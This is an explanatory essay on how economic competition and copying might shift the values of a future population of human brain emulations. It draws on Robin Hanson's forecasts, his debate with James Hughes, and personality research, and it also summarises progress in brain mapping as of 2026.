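# How economic selection might shape the values of a population of brain emulations

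## What brain emulations are and how selection could change their values

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Nobody has made one yet. If someone did, the emulated person would be stored as a file, and whoever held the file could run copies of it on many machines. Copies who earned or saved more could pay for further copies of themselves, so the traits of successful workers would become more common. Over many rounds of copying, this economic selection might produce a population whose values differ a good deal from those of humanity today. "Values" here means all of a person's preferences, desires and moral convictions, the broad sense that the economist Robin Hanson used in *If Uploads Come First* (1994).

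Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. In both works he predicts that competition would fill the economy with copies of a small number of people. Other writers accept that prediction but expect different people to be copied, such as the most obedient or the most patient.

### From a brain to a program

In the method Hanson described in 1994, neuroscientists would first learn how each kind of small unit of brain tissue, perhaps a synapse or a cell, changes its state in response to signals from its neighbours. They would then take apart a real brain, record the state and connections of every unit, and combine models of the units into a model of the whole brain. If the unit models are good enough, the whole model should respond to the same inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain. Nobody would need to know how the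 brain produces a joke or a legal argument. Hanson compares this to porting software, because a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program.

"Good enough" is a demanding standard for an emulation. Hanson expected that models that fell slightly short, such as those that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He left open whether a successful emulation would feel anything, but he thought many people would believe it did because it would act as if it did.

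*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that merely matches the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The diary model also has at most the values expressed in the diary, whereas an emulation would carry over the person's other values too, including any the person never noticed or never admitted.

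### How copying differs from having children

Hanson compares an emulation deciding whether to make a copy of itself to a person deciding whether to have a child. The decisions are alike in some respects, since both consider the cost, the life the newcomer could afford, and how much they would like to have another being like themselves around. But a child takes about two decades to raise and train, and picks up much of its outlook from people other than its parents. A copy starts as a trained adult with all of the original's memories and habits, and can go to work the same day. The two minds are identical at the moment of copying and diverge only as their experiences differ. All the emulations copied from one original human form a clan.

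This affects both the speed and the accuracy of selection. Among biological humans, differences in family size change a population's values slowly. Hanson's example of a fast-growing group is the Hutterites, a religious community in the United States whose families averaged nine children for a century. Even if every child stayed and married within the group, it would grow only about four and a half times per generation. Meanwhile, the surrounding economy and culture would change several times over, so traits that were advantageous at the start might not be by the end. Emulations could multiply as fast as factories could build hardware and someone could pay for it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, largely because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines.

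Copying passes on values more accurately than parenting does, so a thrifty emulation makes a thrifty copy, whereas a thrifty parent may raise a spendthrift. Hanson concluded in 1994 that ideas picked up from outside the family would interfere less with selection among emulations than among humans.

### Copying, adaptation and editing

The values of a population of emulations could change because employers copy some people more than others, because the same people adapt to new circumstances, or because someone edits their minds. The forecasts often don't distinguish between these processes. In 1994, for example, Hanson discussed people who accept low pay, values that drift with age or under extreme conditions, and drug-like modification, all within a few paragraphs.

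A population might begin with two emulations, Ana, who is content to work 12 hours a day, and Ben, who is content to work 6, so the average is 9. Ana's copies earn enough to double their number every year, and Ben's every two years. After ten years there are 1,024 copies of Ana and 32 of Ben, and the average has risen to about 11.8 hours. The average rose only because Ana's copies multiplied faster, since neither Ana nor Ben changed their mind about anything.

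Now suppose that Ana grew up in a rich country, cared little for religion or hierarchy, and lives as an emulation on low pay. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that poverty would push emulations back towards values he associates with farming societies, including honour, order, religion and work, and away from leisure, travel and variety. All of Ana's copies could shift in this way without changing her clan's share of the population. But adaptation need not make people more alike. In 1994 Hanson thought that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to differ from the rest, including in their values. He pointed to identical twins, who he said differ more when raised together than when raised apart.

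A company could edit values by starting two hundred copies of Ana from the same saved moment, giving each a different mind tweak (a small software change comparable to the effect of a drug), and keeping the version that no longer misses music. Hanson foresaw such experiments without advocating them, though he suspected that ordinary human values were varied and flexible enough to make them unnecessary. In his later book, he judged that editors were more likely to weaken an inclination, such as one towards art, sex or parenting, than to remove a major human capacity.

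A little arithmetic separates unequal copying from the other two processes. If each clan has a share of the population and a typical value, such as preferred working hours, then:

change in the average = sum over clans of (new share − old share) × old value + sum over clans of new share × (new value − old value)

The first sum is the effect of unequal copying, and the second is the effect of changes within the clans, through adaptation or editing. If ten years of low pay also moved Ana's copies to a 13-hour day, the average would reach about 12.8 hours. Unequal copying would account for 2.8 of the extra hours and adaptation for the remaining 1.0.

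Unequal copying alone can only spread values that some scanned person already held, so the choice of people to scan limits which values can become common. Adaptation can go beyond that limit, but only as far as human flexibility allows, and some of it might reverse if circumstances improved. Editing could in principle produce values that no human has ever held. The processes also reinforce one another, since an edited copy who earns more will get copied more.

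### What "representative" could mean

Selection could make such a population less representative of humanity in more than one way. It could shift the average, as it did from 9 hours to 11.8. It could also reduce variety, even if the average stays the same. If employers wanted only people who liked a 9-hour day, a population that began with Ana, Ben and a 9-hour worker named Carla could end up consisting only of copies of Carla. The average would still be 9 hours, but nobody would be left who thought as Ana or Ben did. Losing dissenters may matter more than a shift in the average to someone who hopes that a civilisation will notice its own mistakes.

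Measurements of the average and variety of a population's values can't settle whether the values that remain are worse, because that judgment requires a moral standard. For example, a population could become less typical of humanity and also kinder.

The answers also depend on whether one counts minds or running time, meaning the amount of thinking and experience that takes place. Emulations could run at very different speeds. Hanson expects working emulations to run typically at about a thousand times human speed, and retired ones to run slowly because slow running is cheap. A thousand retirees who each ran at a thousandth of human speed would outnumber one such worker a thousand to one, but the worker would have a thousand times their combined running time. If the two groups held different values, the typical member by number of minds would differ from the typical member by running time.

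Weighting the population by wealth gives a different result, because biological humans might be a tiny part of it and still own a good deal of the hardware. Hanson expects their share of total wealth to fall even as the amount they own rises quickly. In 1994 he noted that taxing copies and paying the proceeds to biological humans who had lost their wages would, if reckoned per copy, tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also thought that emulations who copied themselves wildly, just because they liked having copies around, would at first be numerous without being correspondingly wealthy, but would lose out in the long run on both measures. Wealth is probably a better guide than running time to who decides what gets built, though running time is probably the better measure of how much life is lived under a given set of values.

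### What the forecasts assume

The forecasts assume that emulations are cheap to copy and that markets are competitive. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) starts from cheap copying and adds that emulations could replace human labour in almost every part of the economy. In a competitive market, a firm that keeps its less productive workers loses business to one that replaces them. Hanson expects this pressure to push pay down close to the cost of running the hardware.

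Regulation has to be weak for selection to change emulations' values. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes "freewheeling" evolutionary developments, meaning ones that nobody steers. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could stop people from making copies to fill every job, but says the surveillance this requires would be hard to achieve.

The remaining premise is that minds are too complex to redesign. Engineers can copy a brain and tweak it a little, but they do not understand it well enough to reorganise it. The choice of whom to scan matters so much because companies cannot write the ideal worker from scratch. Forecasts differ in how far they keep this premise, and those that end with workers stripped of leisure or play rely more on editing than Hanson does.

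These premises are all assumptions rather than findings. Hanson says he chose the assumptions in his book either because they seemed most likely or because they were simple enough to support further analysis. He seems to have assumed low regulation more for simplicity, since he expected voters to react strongly to competition from "machine-people".

### Where emulation stands in late 2026

Emulation research has got about as far as the fruit fly. In September 2026 a team from Google, the Janelia research campus and other institutions published a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes as the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026). A wiring map is not yet an emulation. In March 2026 the San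 Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model cannot form memories because its connections do not change with experience. On the scale Zanichelli and colleagues use, a network with completely fixed connections is at the "pure simulation" end for learning. An emulated worker who could not learn would be of little use to an employer, and its values could not adapt.

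The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. As of 2025, the largest piece mapped at the level of individual synapses was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstruction in recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, which is likely too low because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Recording a brain's activity is even harder, and no one has captured more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Stanford researchers announced a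 "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026, but they plan to train an AI model on scans of roughly 100 people, not to copy any one person's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

Artificial intelligence has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which undercuts a premise of Hanson's forecasts. In *The Age of Em* he assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived, leaving a long period in which employers wanted emulated people. As of late 2026, designed AI, meaning minds that people build or train without copying anyone's brain, already does a good deal of skilled work, while no one has emulated a mouse. AI may also speed up emulation, since much of the fall in brain-mapping costs came from AI tools that trace neurons automatically. But Hanson wrote in 1994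 that the era of uploads would be over once human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost, and on present trends that could happen before the era begins. His forecasts, and the others that need emulated people to do most of the world's paid work, are therefore best read as describing what competition would do to human values if copies of human beings were still the workers employers wanted.

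## Hanson's 1994 forecast: copies of people willing to work for the least

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson uses the example of one emulation, a contract lawyer, to work out what competition would do. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she has no strong feelings about having another of herself around. She would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. Most of his forecast follows from how much money the copy would need for that.

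### How pay falls to the lowest acceptable wage

She says yes if the copy's wages as a contract lawyer, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover the minimum she thinks a life needs. The copy may not need any starting money. When expected pay is well above her minimum, a lender can lend the copy the price of its hardware, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist.

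Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, which lowers pay a little. While pay stays above the original lawyer's minimum, she and her copies have the same reason as before to agree to another copy. Copying stops when pay reaches that minimum. Hanson accepts that most emulations might reject this reasoning. His argument requires only a small number who accept it, as long as that number is still too large for them to conspire to keep their pay up.

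Suppose an emulated lawyer costs 10 a day to run, including repayments on the hardware, and three equally able lawyers have become emulations. Dina would not want a copy of herself to live on less than 100 a day. Erik's minimum is 30 and Farah's is 12. Lawyers currently earn 200, so all three agree to be copied, and pay starts to fall. Once it drops below 100, Dina stops making copies, and her existing copies must find another trade or give up. The same happens to Erik below 30. Farah's copies keep multiplying until pay reaches 12, which leaves each of them 2 a day after running costs. If clients want a million lawyers at that price, all million are copies of Farah. The average minimum has fallen from about 47 among the three originals to 12. There are more lawyers than ever, although most of the original profession has lost its work.

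Pay stopped at 12 only because Farah would not accept less. Hanson calls this a values limit. If a company scanned a fourth lawyer who would accept 11, her copies would replace Farah's. The subsistence limit is lower still. At that point, cutting a worker's living standard further would reduce her output so much that she could not afford even the lower standard. Hanson grants that few people who would make productive emulations would accept subsistence pay today. He expects selection to push pay towards that level anyway, because each round of copying favours whoever would accept the least.

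Hanson notes in a footnote that the relevant wage is pay per piece of work, not per day. If Dina drafted ten contracts a day and Farah drafted one, then at their minimum wages Dina's contracts would cost 10 each and Farah's 12, so Dina's copies would fill the trade. High ability can therefore make up for expensive tastes, and Hanson's later book gives much more attention to the traits of highly productive people. He also expected one clan to have more trouble taking over creative work, where a million workers who think alike would be at a disadvantage. In contract law he thought uniformity might help, since clients would know exactly what they were getting.

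There is a gap between saying that Farah's copies would win and saying that they would earn 12. Once Dina and Erik have dropped out, nobody else will work for less than 30. If Farah's copies agreed not to undercut one another, they could charge just under 30. Hanson foresaw something like this in 1994, when he suggested that some clans might decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could recover the cost of training, much as software firms charge more than the cost of one extra copy. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he gave a fuller formula:

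wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job

With a million copies, the training term nearly vanishes. The last term could stay large if no second clan had a minimum close to Farah's. Even then, a well-organised clan that earned 29 a day would have driven out Dina and Erik, so the prediction about who gets copied is more robust than the one about what they earn.

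The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticises other parts of Hanson's forecast, agreed in a post on Econlib that wages would fall to subsistence once intelligent machines were cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for workers. Wages could rise before then, so an early rise would not count against the forecast. In a later growth model, described in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson found that human wages rise at first, while machines do only a few jobs and make the remaining workers more valuable, and can fall once machines do most jobs.

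### How lenders would speed up the selection

In the example, copies of Dina and Erik come into existence and then lose their livelihoods. Lenders with some foresight could avoid financing such copies. While pay is still 200, a lender can ask what each person's copy would do if pay dropped to 20. Erik's copy would rather stop, and the lender would lose the money. Farah's copy would keep up the payments. Hanson therefore expects investors to look for the few capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", because they are the most likely to repay. This would make values change faster than through blind trial and error.

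If lenders choose people with extreme values, who have always been content with very little, we can roughly predict what the resulting population will want. This is harder if they choose people with pliable values, who can come to accept conditions they would once have refused, because the population's values will then depend on the conditions it meets. Hanson thought that the most extreme of the original people would take over quickly, and that further change would depend on how far people's values could drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Pliability would therefore matter more over time, making the forecast less definite.

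Hanson suggests that lenders could also refuse a loan to anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted elsewhere, or lend to a whole clan as a single borrower. Either practice would favour people who honour their copies' debts.

Luck and timing could also affect who was copied most. If scanning a brain cost far more than copying an emulation, the first few people scanned would have long experience and a proven record before others arrived. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen might then fill almost every kind of job. He guessed that many of them could be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if permission to dissect their brains were easier to get. With such a head start, an experienced clan asking for a wage of 12 might keep its jobs against a newcomer who would accept 11, and the population's values would depend a good deal on who had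 signed up early.

### Why selection would favour long-term return

Hanson expects this process to favor the clan of copies that earns the highest long-term return on everything it pays for, including copies, new skills and even leisure. Copies cost money, so that clan can eventually afford the most of them. He does not expect the winners to be people who make as many copies as they can or live as poorly as they can. A clan that copies itself for company soon has members who cannot cover their costs, while one that is reluctant to copy itself leaves profitable jobs to others. A clan that lives in extreme poverty can also fail, because if it never spends anything on retraining, it cannot change trades when demand for its work falls.

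Small differences in saving have large effects over many rounds of growth. Imagine two lineages, each consisting of one emulation and all the copies descended from it. They start with equal wealth and earn the same returns. The first reinvests all of its income, and the second reinvests 90 per cent and spends the rest on music. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the second doubles 90 times while the first doubles 100 times:

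second lineage ÷ first lineage = 2⁹⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰⁰ = 1/1,024

In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson said that today's economy doubles every 15 years and that an economy of copyable workers might double every month. A hundred doublings would take 1,500 years at today's rate, which is longer than any human family keeps a habit, but a little over eight years at the monthly rate.

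The music lovers' total wealth in this example has doubled 90 times, and they may be perfectly happy, but they have become a negligible part of the population. That matters to someone who cares what most minds value, but perhaps not to the music lovers. The example also assumes that the music brought no return. If an evening of music improved the next day's work, it would count as an investment, and selection would favour it. Hanson predicts only the loss of "frills" that do not contribute enough to long-term productivity, and he does not estimate how much of ordinary life that covers.

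### The values Hanson expects

The most direct prediction is that emulations would value life even when it is hard. Farah might accept 12 a day because she greatly enjoys being alive, or because she has never expected much. An employer would see no difference, and selection for low pay alone would not favour either kind of person.

Hanson also expects emulations to care less about the end of a single copy. Suppose it costs 10 to make a copy and let it try a new line of business, with one chance in ten of earning 200. The average return is 20, twice the cost. If the venture fails, the copy runs out of money and loses its hardware. Someone who sees this as a nine-in-ten chance of death will refuse, but someone who thinks a failed copy loses only its experiences since the copying, much as a drunk person forgets a party, will accept. Lineages with the second view can take more good opportunities,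 so they should grow faster.

They would still have reason to protect the lineage's total wealth. A lineage might repeatedly stake everything it owns on an even chance of tripling its money or losing it all. Each bet would multiply its wealth by 1.5 on average, but after ten bets only about one such lineage in a thousand would have anything left. In a footnote, Hanson infers that selection would favour a roughly logarithmic attitude to short-term gains and losses, in which every doubling of wealth counts equally. *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list post (Hanson 1997), cites a model by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley in which selection favours the same attitude among investors who reproduce asexually, along with patience and accurate beliefs. The same person could therefore be relaxed about the end of a copy and very careful about the lineage's savings, which would be an odd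 mixture by present standards.

Selection would no longer favor wanting children. The first emulation methods probably could not model a growing brain, and even if later ones could, a child would cost a great deal before earning anything. Hanson granted that children bring new perspectives, but said that enough adults could supply these more cheaply. He thought the desire for children might be the hardest to change, so for some time many emulations might want children they could not afford, while people who had never wanted any would have a small advantage.

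### The model of preferences that Hanson cites

These predictions rest on a general claim that inherited values eventually come to promote growth in numbers. Hanson cites *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, by the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990), for this claim. In their model, population size depends on people's resources, and people can differ in how they value work, saving and consumption. At equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that lead to the greatest reproductive success, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. These people save as if they cared about every future generation as much as their own.

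Economists call the resulting level of saving the golden rule. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, describes it as the rate that gives the highest steady consumption across generations. Suppose a farm's yearly harvest equals the square root of its stock of tools, and a tenth of the tools wear out each year. A family that always puts 20 per cent of the harvest into new tools ends up consuming 1.6 units a year, because it has too few tools. A family that puts in 80 per cent also ends up with 1.6, because it leaves so little of the harvest to consume. Putting in half gives 2.5, the most the farm can provide indefinitely.

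The best preferences depend on the environment. According to Collins, Hansson and Stuart conclude that harsh environments favour people who like to work and save, and suggest that this may be why regions with hard winters were the first to escape subsistence living. If the same holds for emulations, a change in hardware costs or available work could change which values spread, so selection would not lead to one fixed character.

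The model assumes that consumption leads to reproductive success. Collins (2011), in *Consumption and fitness*, finds this reasonable over very long periods, but adds that people in rich countries consume far more than is biologically justified. Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in their review *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, note that Hansson and Stuart do not say how people divide their resources between consuming and reproducing. This division would matter greatly among emulations, because money a copy spends on its own pleasures cannot buy another copy. The model's conclusion about population size therefore applies better to emulations than its conclusion about consumption.

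It also leaves out sexual reproduction. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, includes it, and finds that people should value benefits a generation away about half as much as benefits now, because a child shares only half of a parent's genes. An emulation's copy starts with all of the original's values, so in this respect the simpler model suits emulations better than the humans it describes. According to Collins, saving in Western countries is well below the golden rule. This may be because the world has changed too fast for human preferences to catch up. Hanson explains falling European populations similarly, and he expects copying to be fast enough for emulations' preferences to catch up.

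Collins points out a further assumption, that savers can keep their property and pass it on. Thieves could steal emulations as well as their savings. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of captive copies working as slaves. Copies of whoever had the weakest security would then fill the trade, whatever pay they would have accepted. In the io9 interview, Hanson answered that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence. That may be true once wages have fallen, but it is less reassuring about the early years, when a stolen lawyer could still earn 200 a day.

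### The debate with James Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes called the forecast a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He and Hanson argued about it by email in 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Much of it concerns whether Hanson was recommending this future or only predicting it. Hanson said he was mainly predicting, and that he had left most questions of regulation open because he was unsure about them. Hughes remained sceptical because Hanson had written so little in his paper about what governments might do.

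Hughes's more important objection was that laws affect which traits are economically advantageous. Employers already prefer workers who work long hours, stay loyal and never organise, but labour laws restrain them. He suggested a 50-hour limit on the working week, a ban on loyalty drugs, and a rule that every emulation must spend at least 30 per cent of its computing time on unpaid activities of its own. He was also willing to limit copying, arguing that people who do not yet exist have no right to be created. In the example of the two lineages, the 30 per cent rule would remove much of the disadvantage of liking music, because the rival lineage would have to take the same time off.

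Hanson replied that people would have enormous incentives to cheat. Suppose an emulation's hardware costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay $1,000,000, or he can secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies are unlikely to report him. Stopping this might require inspecting every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, and every country would have to take part. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise pay to more than ten times its unregulated level. Hughes agreed that global governance would be needed, but he expected surveillance to become cheaper and thought voters should decide how much of it to accept.

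Hanson's example makes a strong case against a high minimum wage that only some countries enforce. It makes a weaker case against the idea that law can influence values, since even imperfect enforcement changes which workers are profitable. But that influence might be unwelcome, because if inspectors caught only some offenders, the fastest-growing clans would include those most willing to break the law and keep quiet about it.

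Hughes also complained that the process would eliminate emulations who wanted unions or minimum wages. Hanson did not deny this, but answered that the only way to avoid such selection would be to severely limit the number of emulations and the number of copies of each person. His 1994 paper implies that refusing low pay in solidarity with others is a losing strategy unless nearly everyone who could do the job joins in. Members of one clan might manage that more easily than strangers because they think alike, so loyalty within clans could survive while loyalty between clans declined.

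Hughes and Hanson did not settle who should benefit from redistribution. Hughes wanted to move wealth from rich to poor. Hanson asked whether a clan with a million members on low pay was the poorest group in society or, by number of copies, the most successful. Hughes admitted this was a serious problem and wondered whether a legislature might need one chamber to represent personalities and another to represent bodies.

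The novelist David Brin, whom the journal invited to comment, thought Hughes had been unfair to attack a first analysis for lacking remedies. But he questioned whether the competition had to take this form. He suggested that a tax on rapid copying, or a more complex and less predictable environment, might make it worthwhile again to raise a few offspring carefully. Brin also expected that emulations who had adapted to fierce competition would think it moral to copy themselves whenever possible, and immoral for hardware owners to stop them. If he is right, limits on copying would be much easier to introduce before such a population existed.

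## The Age of Em: the personality and values of the most productive people

In 1994 Hanson was mainly interested in who would accept the least pay, but *The Age of Em* focuses more on who would do the best work. Hanson still expects pay to fall. Once companies have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful mind tweaks, he expects almost all wages to be within about four times the cost of keeping a worker running. But employers would want the workers who get the most done on each machine, so he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

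Hanson gives two reasons why a population of emulations would hold different values from ours. Employers would copy people whose personalities make them productive, and certain values tend to come with those personalities. The copies would also be poor, and he thinks poverty makes people more conservative. Both arguments lead him to expect hard-working, religious emulations. But evidence for one argument does not support the other, and on some questions they lead to opposite predictions.

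### The portrait

Hanson expects that productive emulations would tend to be married, religious, smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable, emotionally stable and early-rising. They would work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. They would act like people who gain and keep power today, flattering their bosses more, criticising them less and asking more directly for what they want.

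Age would add to this, since Hanson expects most emulations to have lived for at least 50 subjective years, around when he thinks productivity peaks. He notes that older people tend to be calmer, more trusting and more conscientious, and less inclined to lie or commit crimes. An employer who copies a 50-year-old gets these traits even if that person lacked them at 20.

Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, as Andy Fitch notes in an interview with him, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. Hanson replied that readers could reject most of the details without damaging the rest. He also spoke of "a few hundred human types" supplying most of the labour market, so the figure of 1,000 clans is best read as a rough guess at the scale.

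In the interview, Hanson mentioned a point he might have stressed more, that companies would first scan people at the peak of their careers but very quickly switch to younger people, who could adapt better to life as an emulation. A company can check a 50-year-old lawyer's record, but for a gifted child it would have only some test results, and the parents would have to agree to a scan that probably destroys the child's brain. The traits of today's high achievers are therefore a less certain guide to the personalities of people whom companies choose for their promise.

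### How well these traits predict productivity

Hanson asks which traits correlate with productivity today, then assumes that emulations would have more of them. This doesn't require knowing why they correlate. If early risers do better work for some reason rooted in their brains, a company that copies the best workers will end up with early risers, even if it doesn't select for early rising.

A characteristic that makes people productive today will help emulations only if the reason it helps still applies in software. Suppose early risers do well mainly because offices open at nine, when late sleepers are still half awake. An emulation's day can begin whenever its employer starts the program, so late sleepers would lose their handicap. Similarly, a married lawyer may get more done partly because her husband cooks dinner, which an emulation does not need. If her marriage helps because her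 husband keeps her calm, companies would have to copy him too. Fitch notes that if one partner is more successful than the other, some of the successful partner's copies would have no spouse.

The evidence on personality in general supports the direction of Hanson's list, but the relationships are weak. In 2022 the psychologists Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick combined the results of more than fifty meta-analyses. They found correlations with job performance of about 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.14 for extraversion and −0.15 for neuroticism, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For agreeableness, the correlation was about 0.10 with performance of all kinds, including schoolwork. Conscientiousness therefore accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in job performance, so many productive people must be careless.

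Grit adds little to the list because it is nearly the same trait as conscientiousness. Marcus Credé and colleagues found in 2017 that the two have a correlation of about 0.84. Intelligence predicts job performance better than any of these personality traits, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced the usual estimate of its correlation with performance from about 0.5 to about 0.3.

All these figures come from comparing ordinary employees with one another, so we can't infer from them whether the best contract lawyer in the world differs from an excellent one in the same ways that an excellent one differs from a poor one. Some trades may also reward traits that are harmful elsewhere, such as emotional instability. Fitch mentions Hanson's suggestion that artistic industries might cultivate emulations with bipolar disorder and copy them just before they enter a manic phase.

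### Agreeableness and conformity

Agreeable people do slightly better work on average, but they often earn less. Timothy Judge and colleagues reported in 2012 that American men who scored low on agreeableness earned about 18 per cent more than men who scored high. The gap among women was about 5 per cent. One likely explanation is that disagreeable people bargain harder.

Who pays for the copies determines which of these findings matters for emulations. An employer who buys the hardware wants the best output for its money and would rather not have a worker who is good at getting raises. A clan that finances its own copies from its earnings might multiply faster if its members bargained well, though strong competition would limit their gains because clients could hire another clan. Hanson expects companies to copy whole teams together, which should favour people who are easy to work with.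 But he also expects emulations to ask for what they want more directly than people do now. The two predictions are compatible if the most-copied emulations are pleasant to their teammates and tough with outsiders, a combination that a single agreeableness score would hide.

Hanson is more definite about conformity. He told Fitch that the people who succeed today often go to the top schools because they have always done what they were told and are good at working out what teachers want. He thinks large organisations reward such people despite the praise for creativity, and expects this to continue among emulations, whose organisations would be larger still. Caplan goes much further and expects outright docility, whereas Hanson expects emulations to fit into organisations well and still be ambitious.

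### Long working hours

The estimate of a 12-hour day comes from Hanson's summary of the book. In a passage drafted for the revised edition, *Boost For Being Best* instead assumes that workers produce the most with a 70-hour week, or ten hours every day. Hanson then calculates how much extra leisure the best clan in a trade could take before the second-best clan became better value.

If an ability is normally distributed among 10 billion people, the best of them is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the second-best is about 0.147 standard deviations behind. Hanson infers from the spread of wages that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person. If we take 4.5 and write *s* for the spread of productivity on a logarithmic scale, the sums are:

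best ÷ median = e^(6.4*s*) = 4.5, so *s* ≈ 0.235

best ÷ second-best = e^(0.147 × 0.235) ≈ 1.035

The winner is therefore about 3.5 per cent ahead, enough to take about 20 minutes off in a ten-hour workday without losing the lead. Hanson gives several reasons to think this estimate is too low. If the gap were 10 per cent, like the average gap in wealth between the world's richest people, the best clan could take about an hour off. The best contract lawyer would still have to work nine hours a day to keep her lead. If she took two hours off, employers would switch to the runner-up.

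Historical evidence gives some reason to doubt the 70-hour figure. The economist John Pencavel studied records of British munitions workers from the First World War and found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week, and more slowly after that. Workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. These were manual workers, and people with unusual stamina might do better. But a company that pays for every hour an emulation runs would not want to buy 14 extra hours that yield almost nothing.

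An emulation economy could have less need of people who love long hours if it used short-lived copies, which Hanson expects to do most of the work. Many of their tasks would take about an hour. An emulation could come back rested from a holiday and make ten copies, each of which works for an hour and then ends. The employer would get ten hours of fresh work without anyone working a long day. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever they learned would be lost. Employers who relied on them would have more need of people who don't mind a copy ending after an hour. Most running time could then go to work even if the emulations had ordinary feelings about leisure.

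### Religion

Religion may be the weakest item on the list in terms of productivity. Religious people tend to score slightly higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness, which counts in its favour. But a 2013 meta-analysis of 63 studies by Miron Zuckerman and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.24 between religiosity and intelligence, and intelligence predicts performance better than those two traits do. Hanson expects emulations to be both smart and religious. Some people are both, but selection for intelligence would tend to work against religion.

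The first scans might also deter many believers. Hanson expects the first emulations to come from productive people who are willing to let a company destroy their brains during scanning. Someone who thinks the soul will leave and the copy will be an impostor has a good reason to refuse. This filter would matter most if the earliest clans kept a lasting advantage.

Hanson also argues that religion could be useful after the scan. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, he suggests that religious emulations might more easily accept deletion when improved versions of themselves came along. A reader replied that religious people are less accepting of death than their reputation implies, and that emulations might worry about damnation. Hanson grants that traditional religions would need to clarify their doctrines on the death and sins of copies. Much would depend on what they decided, since a church that taught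 that every ended copy was a lost soul would be a serious obstacle to an employer who used a thousand copies a day.

### From personality to values

Even if employers copied people with a known set of traits, we would not necessarily know what those people valued. Traits and values are probably connected, though. Lundberg (2012) cites earlier work suggesting that personality is related both to what people can do and to what they want. Conscientious people, for example, are self-disciplined, which employers like, but they also place a high value on order, so a company that chose them for their self-discipline would also get workers who value order.

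In a 2015 meta-analysis, Laura Parks-Leduc and colleagues measured how personality traits correlate with values. Agreeable people tended to value the welfare of those close to them (a correlation of about 0.6) and to care less about power (about −0.4). People high in openness to experience tended to value independent thought (about 0.5), and conscientious people tended to value security (about 0.4) and conformity (about 0.3). Emotional stability had almost no connection with values, so we could predict little about the values of people selected for being calm.

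These connections are stronger than those between personality and job performance, but Hanson's argument needs both steps. If conscientiousness were the only link between productivity and valuing security, the correlations would multiply:

productivity and valuing security = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

Someone six standard deviations above the mean in productivity would then value security only about half a standard deviation more than average. Nearly a third of ordinary people would value it more than she would. Other traits could also cancel the effect. Openness has a small positive correlation with performance and goes with less respect for conformity, so a company that selected for performance could raise both conscientiousness and openness and leave respect for conformity about the same.

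Selecting for married people may also select for other values. Akerlof and Rayo (2023) used American survey answers about premarital sex and gender roles to sort people into "traditional" and "modern" groups. The traditional group was more likely to have married, to favour spanking, and to want obedient children rather than children who think for themselves. So if companies did prefer married people, they would get somewhat more traditional people, at least from the United States. The two groups hardly differed on trust, so some values vary little even between traditional and modern people.

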